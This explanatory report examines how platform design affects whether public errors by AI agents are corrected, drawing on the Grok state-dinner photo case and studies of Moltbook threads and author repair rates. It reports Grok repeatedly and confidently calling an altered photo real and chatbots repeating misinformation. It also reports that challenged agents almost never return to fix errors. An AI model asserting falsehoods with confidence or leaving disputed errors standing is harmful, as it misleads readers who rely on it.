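# How platform design decides whether the public errors of AI agents are corrected

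## What has to happen before an AI agent's public error is corrected?

An AI agent is a program built on a language model that can act without a person approving each step. In public discussion, this means posting, replying or voting. Agents have had their own forum, Moltbook, since January 2026, and on X (formerly Twitter) people ask the AI assistant Grok to check claims in their conversations. Some of what these programs post is wrong. Platforms have long dealt with people's errors through replies, votes, notes, edits and deletions. How well these work on agents' errors depends a good deal on how the platform arranges them, and researchers began to measure this on a large scale in 2026.

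A case from September 2026 shows how an error can persist after it has been exposed. Donald Trump gave a state dinner at the White House for the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on September 24. By the next morning, people were sharing a picture in which Elon Musk, the owner of X, appeared to balance cutlery on a finger at the table. Someone had altered a photograph that Kevin Dietsch took for Getty Images to make it. Novak (2026) describes asking Grok about the picture for the technology site Gizmodo in *If You Ask Grok, Elon Musk Acted Like a Jackass*. Grok called it real. When Novak asked what Musk was doing and why he held his silverware like that, Grok gave an innocent explanation each time. Novak asked again whether the photo was real, and Grok said it was sure. ChatGPT and Gemini rejected the picture, and Copilot found too little evidence either way.

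When Novak published, X displayed no note on the picture. A day later, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) reported that users were mocking Grok. A second fake picture of the same dinner fooled Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the United Nations, who shared it as "Photo of the year" and later deleted his post. On 28 September, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) identified a picture of Trump, Xi, Musk and others raising a toast, apparently the one Waltz had shared, as AI-generated. Waltz's deletion kept new readers from seeing the picture on his account, but people who had already seen it there did not learn from the deletion that it was fake.

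### The correction chain

Five things have to happen for an AI agent's public error to be corrected. Someone notices the error. Someone challenges it by posting a reply that disputes the correctness, evidence or meaning of the earlier message. The author or the platform responds. The correction is added in a reply, on the post, in the text itself or on another website. Finally, the people who saw the error see the correction.

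Some corrections skip a step, as when an author spots the mistake unprompted. When all five steps are needed, the chance that a particular reader ends up corrected is p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅, where each p is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. If each step has an 80% chance, the product is about 33%. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor, so if only 2% of readers see the correction, the result cannot rise above 2%, however much agents improve at answering challenges.

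Grok answered every question about the dinner picture, but its answers repeated the error, so the correction failed at the response stage. An answer counts as a repair only if it resolves the challenge by correcting, clarifying, conceding or giving evidence. Waltz, by contrast, withdrew an error but, according to Novak, answered nobody.

Moltbook supplied an example of the response working in its first days. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook*, a blog post by the writer Scott Alexander, describes an agent that posted a recollection from "last year". Alexander was doubtful, since the software behind most of the forum's agents had come out only at the very end of December, and other agents in the thread were doubtful too. The author, which went by the name Emma, came back and pointed to a comment by its owner on Reddit. Alexander looked it up. The comment existed, was eight months old, and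 gave the assistant's name as Emma. Here the challenged post had some support after all, and the evidence stood in the same thread as the doubt. (Alexander could not tell how the agent "remembered" the episode, or whether its owner had suggested the post.)

An AI agent can also fail to use a correction that already exists. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online. Multiple chatbots returned misinformation both before and after Full Fact published articles on the claims.

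Even when the party at fault admits an error quickly, people who saw the error may miss the correction if it appears elsewhere. In October 2026, Meta's automated protections wrongly took down the Instagram account of the No Kings protest movement (Hutchinson, 2026, *Recent mistakes highlight the risks of AI*). Meta's spokesperson Andy Stone acknowledged the mistake on 17 October. He explained the next day that an AI tool had been reading profiles and posts in intense bursts, which the system mistook for hostile bot traffic. Stone published both statements on Threads, a different Meta app, so a follower who used only Instagram had no particular reason to see them. The error was an enforcement decision rather than a post, but the same problem arises when a post is corrected somewhere other than where it appeared.

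### The parts of a thread

A thread is a post and all the replies under it. In this invented example, agent A posts a command for tidying up backups and says the command leaves older copies alone, when it actually deletes them.

| Comment | Author | Replies to | Depth | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | the post | 1 | Thanks A for the tip |
| 2 | C | the post | 1 | Objects that the command deletes older copies; cites the manual |
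| 3 | A | comment 2 | 2 | Concedes the point and gives a safe version |
| 4 | D | comment 3 | 3 | Asks whether the safe version runs on older systems |
| 5 | E | the post | 1 | Recommends the original command to others |

A comment's thread depth is how many replies it is from the original post, with a direct reply at depth 1. Two of the five comments reply to another comment rather than to the post, so the nesting rate is 40%. Comment 2 is the challenge. In comment 3, the challenged author posts again, which is called author return, and makes the repair. The thread contains a closed correction loop because the author returned, the exchange continued, and the repair was substantive.

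None of this happens unless A finds out about comment 2. That depends on reply affordance, meaning what the platform lets or prompts a participant to do with a reply, including seeing it, getting a notification about it, and answering it. An agent whose routine is to read the newest posts and comment on them may never look at its own thread again.

Ranking is the order in which the platform displays posts and comments, often by votes. If E's recommendation gets more votes than C's objection and the page sorts by votes, readers see the bad advice twice before they see the warning. The repair, at depth 2, appears even further down.

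An attached note appears on the post itself, so readers can see it without opening the comments. X's Community Notes are the best-known example. Correction reach is the share of people exposed to an error who also see its correction. If 1,000 readers see A's post and 150 of them read as far as the correction in comment 3, correction reach is 15%. If the platform instead attaches a note after 600 of those readers have left for good, the note can reach at most the other 400, or 40%. Correction reach depends on both placement and timing, and a platform can do well on one and badly on the other.

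### Where AI agents post

Moltbook is the main setting in which agents talk mostly to one another. According to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht built it within days, with the help of his own AI agent, as a forum that only agents could post to directly. Humans may watch. Its design closely follows Reddit's, according to *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026). An agent posts in a topical community called a submolt, and other agents vote the post up or down and comment on it. Comments can answer comments, so each discussion forms a tree, and the feed can rank posts by score.

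Agents post to Moltbook through a programming interface, which lets one program send requests to another, rather than by opening a page and pressing a button. Most of what is known about the routine behind those requests comes from *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), a University of Passau paper that traced it through the platform's files. The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that stays active on its owner's computer. The owner installs Moltbook as a "skill", a text file describing a capability. That file instructs the agent to add Moltbook to its heartbeat, a timer that fires every 30 minutes by default. At each beat, the agent fetches an instruction file from Moltbook's server and follows it step by step, checking the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. An agent registers with a single request to the interface, after which a human verifies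 it by email and with a post on X.

Moltbook's operators can write "read the replies to your posts" into the file that its agents execute. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that agents follow the checklist they execute and largely ignore advice kept elsewhere. Human forums don't have this kind of influence, because an author can ignore a notification.

The file matters more because an agent may not remember posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues say Moltbook agents have no persistent memory across sessions. Platformer, citing the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that OpenClaw keeps a kind of memory in text files. The two accounts are hard to reconcile fully, though notes on disk help an agent only if it reads them. In one of the most upvoted early posts that Astral Codex Ten collected, an agent complained of constantly forgetting things and admitted it had registered a second account after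 forgetting the first.

Meta now owns the forum. Bloomberg's *Meta to Acquire Moltbook, Viral Social Network for AI Agents* (2026) reported the agreement on 10 March. Sobhan's *Meta to acquire Moltbook, social media site for AI agents* (2026) says Schlicht and his co-founder Ben Parr were to join Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI division. Moltbook is still active but much quieter than at its launch. De Marzo and colleagues counted almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments between 27 January and 6 October 2026. The number of agents active in a week peaked near 124,000 during the launch and has since fallen to less than a tenth of that. In early October, agents were still adding roughly 10,000 posts and several tens of thousands of comments a day, but only a few tens of new agents became active each day.

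Grok works in a different setting, where people call on it in threads among humans. A user tags it under a post to ask whether the post is true, and everyone in the thread can read its reply. People can then repeat its errors outside the thread. During the No Kings protests of 2025, Grok gave wrong answers about the broadcaster MSNBC's aerial footage of the crowds. The false story dated the footage to 2017, but it was from 2025. *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on “fact Checking AI”*, from That's Nonsense, reports that many high-profile posts by US politicians relied on Grok's answers. A correction under Grok's original reply would have done little to help people who saw the claim in a politician's post.

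Some agents write corrections or edit shared text. X, for instance, lets AI programs draft Community Notes, and an agent with editing rights on a wiki can replace a false sentence. Wiki readers don't have to find the correction among replies, because the page shows only the current version. But an agent can also add an error to the page, with no visible dispute beside it.

### How much of Moltbook is people

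Any study of how Moltbook's agents handle errors has to account for the humans behind them. Owners can let an agent post whatever it likes, give it a topic, or dictate the exact text. Platformer found that many of the most popular X posts about Moltbook were fake, and that it can be impossible to tell whether a bot or a person was responsible for a given post on Moltbook itself. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people were operating the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have. Only about 185,000 agents posted or commented during the period De Marzo and colleagues covered.

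*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), a Tsinghua University study, used posting rhythm to separate autonomous activity from human-prompted activity. An agent left to its heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, and a person who steps in breaks the rhythm. Li measured evenness by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours give a value of about 0.1, while gaps of 6 minutes, 12 minutes, 30 minutes and 12 hours give a value well above 1. Li treated values below 0.5 as a sign of autonomous posting and values above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

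Of the 7,807 agents with at least three posts, 26.5% fell on the autonomous side, 36.8% on the human side and 36.7% in between. Li also traced six phenomena that made headlines, such as the agents' invented religion and their claims to be conscious. None began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three began with accounts that had irregular timing and one with an account that had a mixed pattern. The accounts behind the other two had posted too little to classify.

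A security breach provided a check by taking Moltbook offline for about 44 hours at the start of February. The restart invalidated every agent's access token, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours afterwards, 87.7% had irregular posting records, compared with 36.9% overall. This is good evidence that irregular posters have attentive owners, but weaker evidence that those owners wrote or ordered the posts. The 44-hour gap would also raise an agent's measured irregularity unless the calculation excludes it. Irregular agents belonged more often to X accounts with no followers, but the association was slight (0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1). Li acknowledges that hosting problems or differently configured personalities could also make posting irregular.

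Even the length of the heartbeat is uncertain. Li puts it at four hours or more, and Zerhoudi and colleagues put it at 30 minutes. They may have seen different versions of the files, since Li's paper dates from 7 February and Zerhoudi's group had logged six changes to the instructions by 9 March. The method requires only that the heartbeat be regular.

Li estimates that traces of human prompting halve with every 0.65 levels of depth in a thread, so only about an eighth remains two levels further down. If that is right, human direction influences the posts that start threads much more than the replies beneath them, where agents would have to dispute and correct an error.

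## Are the threads of AI agents deep enough for an error to be disputed?

A dispute takes at least three messages: a claim, a challenge and an answer. If the claim is in the post, the challenge can be a direct reply at depth 1, with the answer at depth 2. If the claim is in a top-level comment, the challenge is at depth 2 and the answer at depth 3. A thread that stops at depth 1 may contain many objections to the post, but no replies to them.

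Authors can answer a critic in a new comment directly under the post, as people do on forums without nested replies. Measures of thread depth don't count these answers, so it also matters whether authors comment in their own threads at all.

### How deep the threads go

The earliest measurements come from *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026), which analysed 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments by 6,159 agents from Moltbook's first three and a half days. Almost every post drew a comment, and the average post drew 7.7 direct replies. But the mean depth of a comment was 1.07, no comment was deeper than 5, and 93.5% of comments got no reply. Holtz notes that Reddit threads commonly reach depth 10 or more once a conversation develops.

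Larger samples from later weeks show much the same pattern. Dube, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do AI Agents Talk About?*, collected 2.8 million comments over 23 days from the 100 largest communities and found 94.7% at depth 1, 5.2% at depth 2 and 0.08% deeper. Ayan (2026), in *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform*, followed the forum for 61 days and found that 93.4% of 11.2 million comments replied directly to a post. Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, found a nesting rate of 6.4% in five Moltbook communities and 66.3% in comparable Reddit communities.

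Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from the 40 days up to 9 March. Nearly 60% of the posts had no comments. Of the 519,297 threads with at least one comment, 85.6% were flat, with no comment answering another, and 0.5% reached depth 3. Of all posts, about 5.7% had a comment that answered another, and about 0.2% had a thread that reached depth 3.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of post authors never commented in their own threads, at any depth. On Reddit, by the figures they cite, 30–40% of authors take part. A long thread isn't necessarily an exchange, since in 39.5% of the threads a single agent other than the author wrote more than half the comments.

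Moltbook's software allows deep threads, and one reached depth 47, so Dube and colleagues looked for an explanation of shallow threads in OpenClaw, the software that runs the agents. An agent loses what it read on Moltbook when its session ends, unless it saves it to a file. Even during the session, the thread is a small part of the text the agent's language model works from. In the one agent whose setup the group measured, instructions, tool descriptions and other standing material took up about 25,300 tokens (word pieces), while a typical post took up about 200.

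Another possible explanation is that Moltbook is new, and new forums may need time to develop conversations. To allow for this, *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook and Reddit over the first six months after each let users create their own communities, which Reddit did in January 2008. Moltbook's conversations were still less coherent and less reciprocal.

### Large threads, small threads and missing comments

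De Marzo and colleagues seem to contradict this evidence, since they found that only 13.2% of discussions were flat and that the median discussion reached depth 3. But those figures cover only discussions with 25 to 99 comments and exclude posts that spam bots had flooded. Zerhoudi and colleagues counted every thread with a comment, and their median thread had two participants.

Small threads are almost bound to be flat, since a lone comment has no other comment to reply to. If every comment after the first has a 6.4% chance of replying to another comment, a thread with two comments will be flat 94% of the time, one with 25 comments about 20% of the time, and one with 50 about 4% of the time. The same tendency to reply mostly to the post can therefore produce both figures.

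A few nested replies scattered at random are less likely to explain the median depth of 3, because they would seldom land on top of one another. Either replies between agents tend to form chains, or these larger discussions have more nested replies than the platform as a whole. In both cases, a post that attracts a few dozen comments usually has some back-and-forth beneath it. Discussions may also have changed over the eight months De Marzo and colleagues studied, since the distribution of depths had one peak at launch and two over the longer period.

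More comments add little depth to a discussion. De Marzo and colleagues measured how a discussion's depth and width (the largest number of comments at any one depth) change with its number of comments, *n*. Depth grew roughly as *n*^0.1 and width as *n*^1.1, so a discussion with ten times as many comments is about 1.3 times as deep and 12.6 times as wide. Width can't keep growing faster than the number of comments, so its exponent holds only over the range they measured. If each comment drew one reply on average, depth and width would both grow as the square root of *n*, so ten times as many comments would make both about 3.2 times as large. When a false post on Moltbook attracts more attention, it will therefore tend to collect more separate reactions rather than a longer argument.

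Ayan offers a different reason for the flat threads. Of the posts in the 61-day sample, 62.8% were "token minting" commands and related transactions, short machine-readable messages that claim units of a cryptocurrency and expect no answer. These posts account for much of the silence on the forum, since only 8.2% of them received a comment, compared with 61.3% of posts in ordinary language. Threads remain shallow even when the transactions are set aside, although Ayan suggests that the shallowness largely goes away. Posts in ordinary language hold 83.7% of all comments, so even if every nested reply on the forum were under one of them, the nesting rate there would be only 7.9%.

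Missing data is a more serious concern. Zerhoudi and colleagues could not page through deep threads in Moltbook's programming interface, so their regular collection captured only some of the nested comments. They later retrieved the full threads for only 7,243 heavily commented posts, about 1.4% of the posts with comments, so their 85.6% is probably somewhat too high. Holtz could retrieve at most 1,000 comments per post, though few posts had that many.

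De Marzo and colleagues avoided the problem of missing comments by analysing only discussions with fewer than 100 comments, which the interface returns whole. These were still wide and shallow, so missing comments can't explain the general pattern. But this excluded the busiest 0.49% of posts, which hold about 62% of all comments. Errors in those posts might have the most readers, and the shape of the discussions under them is the least certain.

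### Replies come within seconds or not at all

A challenge can also fail because nobody answers it in time. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, timed the replies to 223,317 comments from Moltbook's first week. Only 9.6% received a direct reply. The median reply took 4.55 seconds, and 98% arrived within five minutes. In a smaller sample from six Reddit communities over nearly the same days, 36.2% of comments received a reply, and the replies took much longer.

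Almost none of the replies in the Moltbook sample came after half an hour or more. Many would have if agents were returning to their threads every 30 minutes or every four hours, because they would usually find a challenge long after it was posted. The fast replies look more like they came from programs that watch the forum continuously, but Eziz cautions that the platform's ranking, posting limits or software that posts in batches could produce a similar pattern. The archive also lacks comments for nearly 42 hours, and almost all of the sample comes from the days after that gap.

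The chance of a reply depended heavily on the community. Eziz sorted communities by keywords in their names and found that 10.95% of comments in social and casual communities received a reply, against 1.72% in communities about building and technical work. A faulty command or a false statement about software is most likely to appear in a technical community, where another agent could often test it. Yet a comment pointing out the error there was less than a fifth as likely to get a reply as a comment in a casual community.

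Researchers also measure reciprocity, which is how often two agents have each responded to the other. Published values for Moltbook range from 1% to 19.7%. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports 12.9%, from a snapshot taken on 4 February.

Part of the spread comes from whether a study counts links or pairs. Holtz drew a link from one agent to another whenever the first had replied to the second. The sample had 70,145 links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs had links in both directions. These mutual pairs account for 19.7% of the links but 10.9% of the pairs. Zerhoudi and colleagues report 18,855 reciprocal cases among 1,151,825 links, which is 1.6%, not the 3.3% they state. Their percentage is correct if the 18,855 cases are pairs and each counts as two links. The table gives all results as percentages of pairs, assuming that Ayan and Li and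 colleagues also counted both links.

| Study | Data up to | Reciprocity as reported | Mutual pairs as a share of all pairs | What counts as a response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz | 31 January | 19.7% | 10.9% | A reply to any post or comment by the other agent |
| Li and colleagues | 4 February | 12.9% | 6.9% | A reply to any post or comment by the other agent |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 9 March | 3.3% | 1.7% | An interaction directed at the other agent |
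| Ayan | 29 March | 2.69% | 1.4% | A comment on the other agent's post |
| Eziz | 4 February | 1.0% | 1.0% | A reply to the other agent in the same thread |

The studies also differ in what they count as a response, which explains more of the spread. In Holtz's data, two agents that comment on each other's posts form a mutual pair, even if neither thread contains an exchange between them. Eziz counted only agents that answered each other within one thread, which is what a dispute requires, and found about 1%. Ayan's measure can't detect a dispute under a post, because an author who answers a critic there is commenting on its own post.

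Tens of thousands of new agents arrived after January, which may also have lowered reciprocity, but Ayan's weekly figure stayed near 2.7% throughout. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 3.3% with 22% for people on Twitter, but the Twitter figure is for accounts that follow each other, not accounts that reply to each other.

### What the replies say

Dube and colleagues tested whether deeper comments stay on the subject. They turned each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and scored how similar the lists were, where 1 means that two lists point in the same direction. A comment's similarity to the one it answered fell from 0.477 at depth 2 to 0.433 at depth 3, while its similarity to the original post rose from 0.230 at depth 1 to 0.335 at depth 3. They attribute the rise to survivorship, because threads that wander off the subject end early and the deep ones that remain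 are more focused.

The fall in coherence is weak evidence that agents argue badly. It is based on fewer than 2,500 comments at depth 3 or below, and a good rebuttal may differ from the claim it answers because it brings in new evidence.

Zerhoudi and colleagues looked for arguments directly, using a language model that other researchers had trained on public debates and social media to label how one message relates to another. It labelled 64.55% of cases as having no argumentative connection, 34.18% as support, 1.26% as rephrasing and 0.01% as conflict. Unconnected messages and rephrasings became more common further down a thread.

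A comment can be about a post without supporting or disputing it. For example, an agent might answer a post about memory with "memory is what makes us who we are". Ayan compared 50,000 real pairs of posts and comments with 50,000 random pairs, and the real pairs were more alike (0.182 against 0.117 on a similar scale). The difference is small but far too consistent to be chance.

The conflict figure of one case in 10,000 is doubtful. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026) examined threads in which agents pass judgement on others and found a challenge in 13 of the 61 that had a usable reply. Such threads probably attract more disagreement than most, but the gap is so wide that the classifier may well be missing the ways agents express disagreement.

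The same study compared Moltbook with PTT, a Taiwanese bulletin board used by people, to see whether short threads explain the lack of dispute. Among threads with at least one usable reply, 21.3% on Moltbook and 65.1% on PTT contained a challenge. Among those with at least three on-topic replies, the shares were 27.8% and 65.5%. After a commenter had agreed with the post, a challenge followed in 27.3% of the Moltbook threads and 56.1% of the PTT threads. Only 36 Moltbook threads were long enough to include, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, agents seem to dispute less than people do, even in longer threads.

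### Does threading cause conversation?

Threads on human forums vary greatly in depth and width. Among the three sources in *LongSocialBench* (2026), a test of how well language models follow online discussions, the technology forum Hacker News has the deepest reply chains, while the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange has shallow but wide threads. Stack Exchange users can edit a wrong answer or vote it down, so they can deal with an error without a deep thread. Comparing these sites can't isolate the effect of layout, because they also differ in their users and purposes. Sites that changed their layout but kept their community provide better evidence.

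Menéame, a Spanish site where users share and discuss news, switched from a chronological list of comments to threads in 2015. In *To Thread or Not to Thread*, Aragón, Gómez and Kaltenbrunner (2017) studied the switch with a regression discontinuity design, which looks for a jump in behavior when a change is made that the trends before and after it can't explain. They found that users replied back to each other more often once comments were threaded.

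The Guardian made a more limited change in 2012, moving its comment sections from no threading to a single level of replies. Budak and colleagues (2017), in *Threading Is Sticky*, found that new commenters became more likely to comment a second time, partly because more comments received a response. But reciprocal exchanges declined, and comments did not become more civil. The single level of nesting may help explain why reciprocity fell at the Guardian but rose at Menéame.

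Both studies support the view that layout affects whether people reply, but neither site assigned users to layouts at random, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the result. The studies measured replies, reciprocity, civility and return visits, but not whether a reply identified a false claim, whether the author conceded, or whether other readers saw the correction. Extra replies could just as well come from two people repeating their positions.

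These results may not apply to AI agents. Moltbook has offered nested replies since its launch, but its threads are still flat. A threaded page encourages people to reply to each other's comments by showing who has answered whom and putting a reply button beside each comment, but agents that post through the API never see that page.

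## When an AI agent is challenged, does it come back and fix the error?

Challenged agents on Moltbook almost never come back and fix the error, according to the main study of challenges there. *Do Agents Repair When Challenged — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with five Reddit communities on similar subjects. The author of a challenged comment returned in 1.2% of cases on Moltbook and 40.9% on Reddit. The true gap is probably smaller, and most of it has little to do with how agents take criticism.

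### What the study counted

Zhang and colleagues used a snapshot of Moltbook that contained 10.7 million comments and ended on 17 February 2026. They chose communities that had at least 750 nested comments and a plausible counterpart on Reddit, and in which no small group of agents had written most of the nested comments. They excluded the technology community because five agents had written 78.5% of its nested comments. They paired the philosophy and "today I learned" communities with their namesakes on Reddit, ponderings with r/Showerthoughts, builds with r/buildapc and, most loosely, ai with r/science. The Reddit comments date from 2018 to 2021, before language models could have written many of them.

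To make the comparison, Zhang and colleagues first measured the nesting rate. They then checked whether a challenge received a direct reply and whether the challenged author's reply contained a repair. Finally, they examined everything posted beneath the challenge to see whether the challenged author returned, the exchange continued, and a repair became visible to other readers.

A program found challenges by searching for phrases such as "source?", "that's wrong", "disagree" and "what do you mean", and repairs by searching for phrases such as "I meant", "my mistake", "fair point" and "you're right". The table gives the average across the five communities on each platform.

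| Measure | Reddit | Moltbook |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 66.3% | 6.4% |
| Challenges that receive a direct reply | 58.8% | 1.8% |
| Challenges that the author answers directly with a repair phrase | 2.6% | 0.0% |
| Challenges after which the author returns anywhere below | 40.9% | 1.2% |
| Challenges followed by at least two further levels of replies | 38.5% | 0.09% |
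| Challenges with a repair phrase from anyone below | 12.6% | 0.35% |

All five pairs show the same pattern, and the average gap in author return stays above 36 points whichever pair is left out.

The program searched only nested comments. In the earlier example of the faulty backup command, C's objection was a direct reply to the post, so the program would have missed it. The great majority of Moltbook comments are also direct replies to posts. Authors probably neglect challenges in those comments too, since Zerhoudi and colleagues found that post authors seldom comment in their own threads, disputed or not.

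People on Reddit seldom used the repair phrases either. Zhang and colleagues checked the repair search against human labels and found that 91% of the repairs it identified were genuine, but that it identified only 48% of the genuine ones. It tended to miss people who supplied evidence or clarified a point without using a stock phrase to concede. Reddit's rate rose to 9.4% when the count included repairs made within 24 hours and elsewhere in the thread, but Moltbook's never rose above 0.5%.

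### One community, step by step

Agents in Moltbook's philosophy community, one of the more talkative of the five, wrote 22,009 comments, of which 1,520 answered another comment. Of those 1,520, 171 contained a challenge phrase. Two of the 171 received a reply, and neither reply contained a repair phrase. At r/philosophy's reply rate for challenges, about 113 of the 171 would have received a reply.

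Challenges in this community were about as likely to get a direct reply as other comments. Eziz found that 1.8% of all comments in Moltbook's philosophy communities received one, which would be about three in 171.

Zhang and colleagues' reply rates fit a set of 769 challenges, while their author-return rates come from a set of about 1,005. This difference would explain why authors in the ai community returned after 1.1% of challenges although no challenge there received a reply. The researchers also describe the two philosophy replies as coming from the challenged author in one place, but elsewhere define the reply rate as counting replies from anyone. The main results include no direct repairs on Moltbook, but a supplementary analysis includes one among 368 challenges in ponderings. Each discrepancy involves only a few comments, but the Moltbook totals are also only a few comments.

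### Model judges and a human annotator

Agents might concede in words that the phrase list doesn't include. To check, Zhang and colleagues had two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each challenged comment, the challenge and everything beneath it. The models used a broad definition of repair that included serious engagement with the criticism.

GPT-5.4 identified a repair in 2.4% of the 1,005 Moltbook cases and 47.4% of 500 Reddit cases, while Claude identified one in 1.5% and 22.2%, respectively. The two models gave the same answer on 99.1% of the Moltbook cases, but high agreement is expected when nearly every answer is "no". Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 on Moltbook and 0.44 on Reddit. Both models found that repair was rare among agents, but their estimates for people differed considerably.

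A trained annotator read 55 of the Moltbook cases and found four repairs, while GPT-5.4 had found three and Claude two. Zhang and colleagues discarded a second annotator's labels because that annotator misunderstood the task and judged whether the challenge was substantive. The human check on the model judges therefore depends on one person and a few positive cases, and includes no Reddit threads.

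The researchers then counted closed correction loops, in which at least two comments followed the challenge and the author, rather than a bystander, made a substantive repair. This happened in only 4 of the 1,005 Moltbook cases (0.4%), compared with 34.4% of cases on Reddit.

The Reddit figure depends heavily on the judge. Claude found repairs of any kind in only 22.2% of the Reddit cases, so under its labels the share of closed loops can't be higher than that. The broad definition also counts a loop as closed when an author defends the original claim at length without correcting anything. The gap would still be large after allowing for either problem, since even a fifth of Reddit's challenges would be about 50 times Moltbook's share.

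### Many of the challenges were not challenges

The phrase search was much less accurate on Moltbook than on Reddit. GPT-5.4 checked 50 comments from each platform that the search had labelled as challenges, without seeing the phrase list. It classified 66% of the Reddit comments as challenges, but only 22% of the Moltbook comments. It also checked 40 Moltbook comments that the search had not labelled as challenges, chosen as difficult cases, and classified 15% of them as challenges. In these samples, a Moltbook comment that the search had labelled as a challenge was only slightly more likely to be one than a difficult case that it had not.

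Part of the trouble is that the program looked for strings of letters anywhere in a comment, so "rule" matched "rules" and "no," matched the end of "piano,". The list also includes common words such as "stop" and "wrong", which people and agents often use when they aren't disagreeing.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate silence on Moltbook with an exchange that may not contain a challenge. One agent praises the idea that human values can't be compressed and must anchor intelligence. Another replies that developers should stop trying to compress values into clean rules. The reply contains both "stop" and "rule", and the researchers call it substantive pushback. It reads more like an extension of the first agent's point, in which case the first agent had nothing to fix.

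False matches make the response rate look too low, because they add comments that never called for an answer. The simplest correction assumes that every author return followed a genuine challenge. The rate for genuine challenges is then the observed rate divided by the share of matches that are genuine:

- Moltbook: 1.2% ÷ 0.22 = 5.5%
- Reddit: 40.9% ÷ 0.66 = 62%

The ratio between the platforms falls from about 34 to about 11. When Zhang and colleagues make the same correction for direct replies, the ratio falls from about 33 to 11. They point out that the difference in percentage points grows from 57 to about 81. Both descriptions are correct, but the ratio better measures how much less likely an agent is to respond.

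This correction overstates the Reddit rate, because people on Reddit also return after replies that aren't challenges. To measure how often, Zhang and colleagues paired each Reddit challenge with a reply that matched no challenge phrase, from the same thread and at nearly the same depth. People returned after 43.5% of the challenges and 37.4% of the other replies. If the false matches behaved like those other replies, the rate for genuine challenges would be (43.5 − 0.34 × 37.4) ÷ 0.66, or about 47%, which is between 8 and 9 times Moltbook's 5.5%.

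The Moltbook rate could be lower than 5.5%, since some returns may have followed false matches. It could also be higher, because the 22% comes from only 50 comments, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 35%.

Another approach is to drop the most ambiguous phrases, which removed 77% of the Moltbook challenges and left 231. Authors returned after 1.5% of these, compared with 44.5% on Reddit. But when Zhang and colleagues individually examined 100 of Moltbook's clearer challenges, they found that eight authors had returned. That is hard to reconcile with 1.5% of 231, which is only three or four. If 8% is nearer the truth, people return between five and six times as often as agents. The size of the gap is quite uncertain, but it is large in every version of the calculation.

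### Most of the gap comes from flat threads

In the matched comparison within Reddit, authors came back after a challenge only 6.1 points more often, on average, than after another reply in the same place. The difference ranged from 2.3 points in r/buildapc to 8.6 in r/science, and correcting for false matches would raise the average to about 9. Most Reddit authors who came back after a challenge would probably have come back after some other reply too.

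On Moltbook, authors hardly ever returned after either kind of comment. An answer to a challenge is a nested comment, so a forum with few nested comments can't have many such answers. The share of comments that are nested equals the average number of replies per comment, because each nested comment replies to exactly one other. That average is 0.66 on Reddit and 0.064 on Moltbook, a tenfold difference. The gap in responses to challenges is about the same size after correcting for the false matches, so Moltbook's low reply rate may explain it without any special reluctance to answer criticism.

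This suggests that training agents to accept criticism more gracefully would achieve little if they rarely return to a thread for any reason. The missing corrections are still harmful, because a reader who finds an unanswered objection on Moltbook has to decide alone who is right.

The few agents that returned often addressed the challenge. Of the 100 clearer challenges, only nine had comments beneath them, and GPT-5.4 classified five of the nine as containing substantive repairs. One agent writing about philosophy conceded a point and restated its position, and another supplied evidence about where a claim had come from. Others replied with a joke about Unix errors, or with praise and self-promotion. Nine cases are too few to establish a rate, but they are consistent with the controlled experiment in the same paper, where models produced far more repair phrases when they could see the challenge.

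Moltbook's youth doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the first six months of each Reddit community. The nesting rate was 56.3% and the author-return rate was 39.6%, both close to the later figures. Direct replies to challenges rose from 38.8% in those early months to 58.8% in later years, so Reddit's communities became more responsive with age. Even when new, they had an advantage over Moltbook because they opened on a site that already had users and habits of discussion.

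An agent or person who doesn't reply to a challenge might still read it and write more carefully afterwards. On Reddit, people hedged their claims more after their first challenge than similar people who had not been challenged. But the increase was 1.8 times as large when the researchers replaced the date of the challenge with an arbitrary earlier date, so these people were evidently changing already. Among 234 challenged agents on Moltbook, the same analysis found no significant change in hedging.

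### A repair can make a claim worse

Zhang and colleagues recorded whether someone objected and how the author responded, but they did not establish who was right, so none of these figures measures how many factual errors were corrected. Many disputes in a philosophy community have no answer that a researcher could check. When there is one, the challenger may be wrong, in which case an author who concedes replaces a true statement with a false one.

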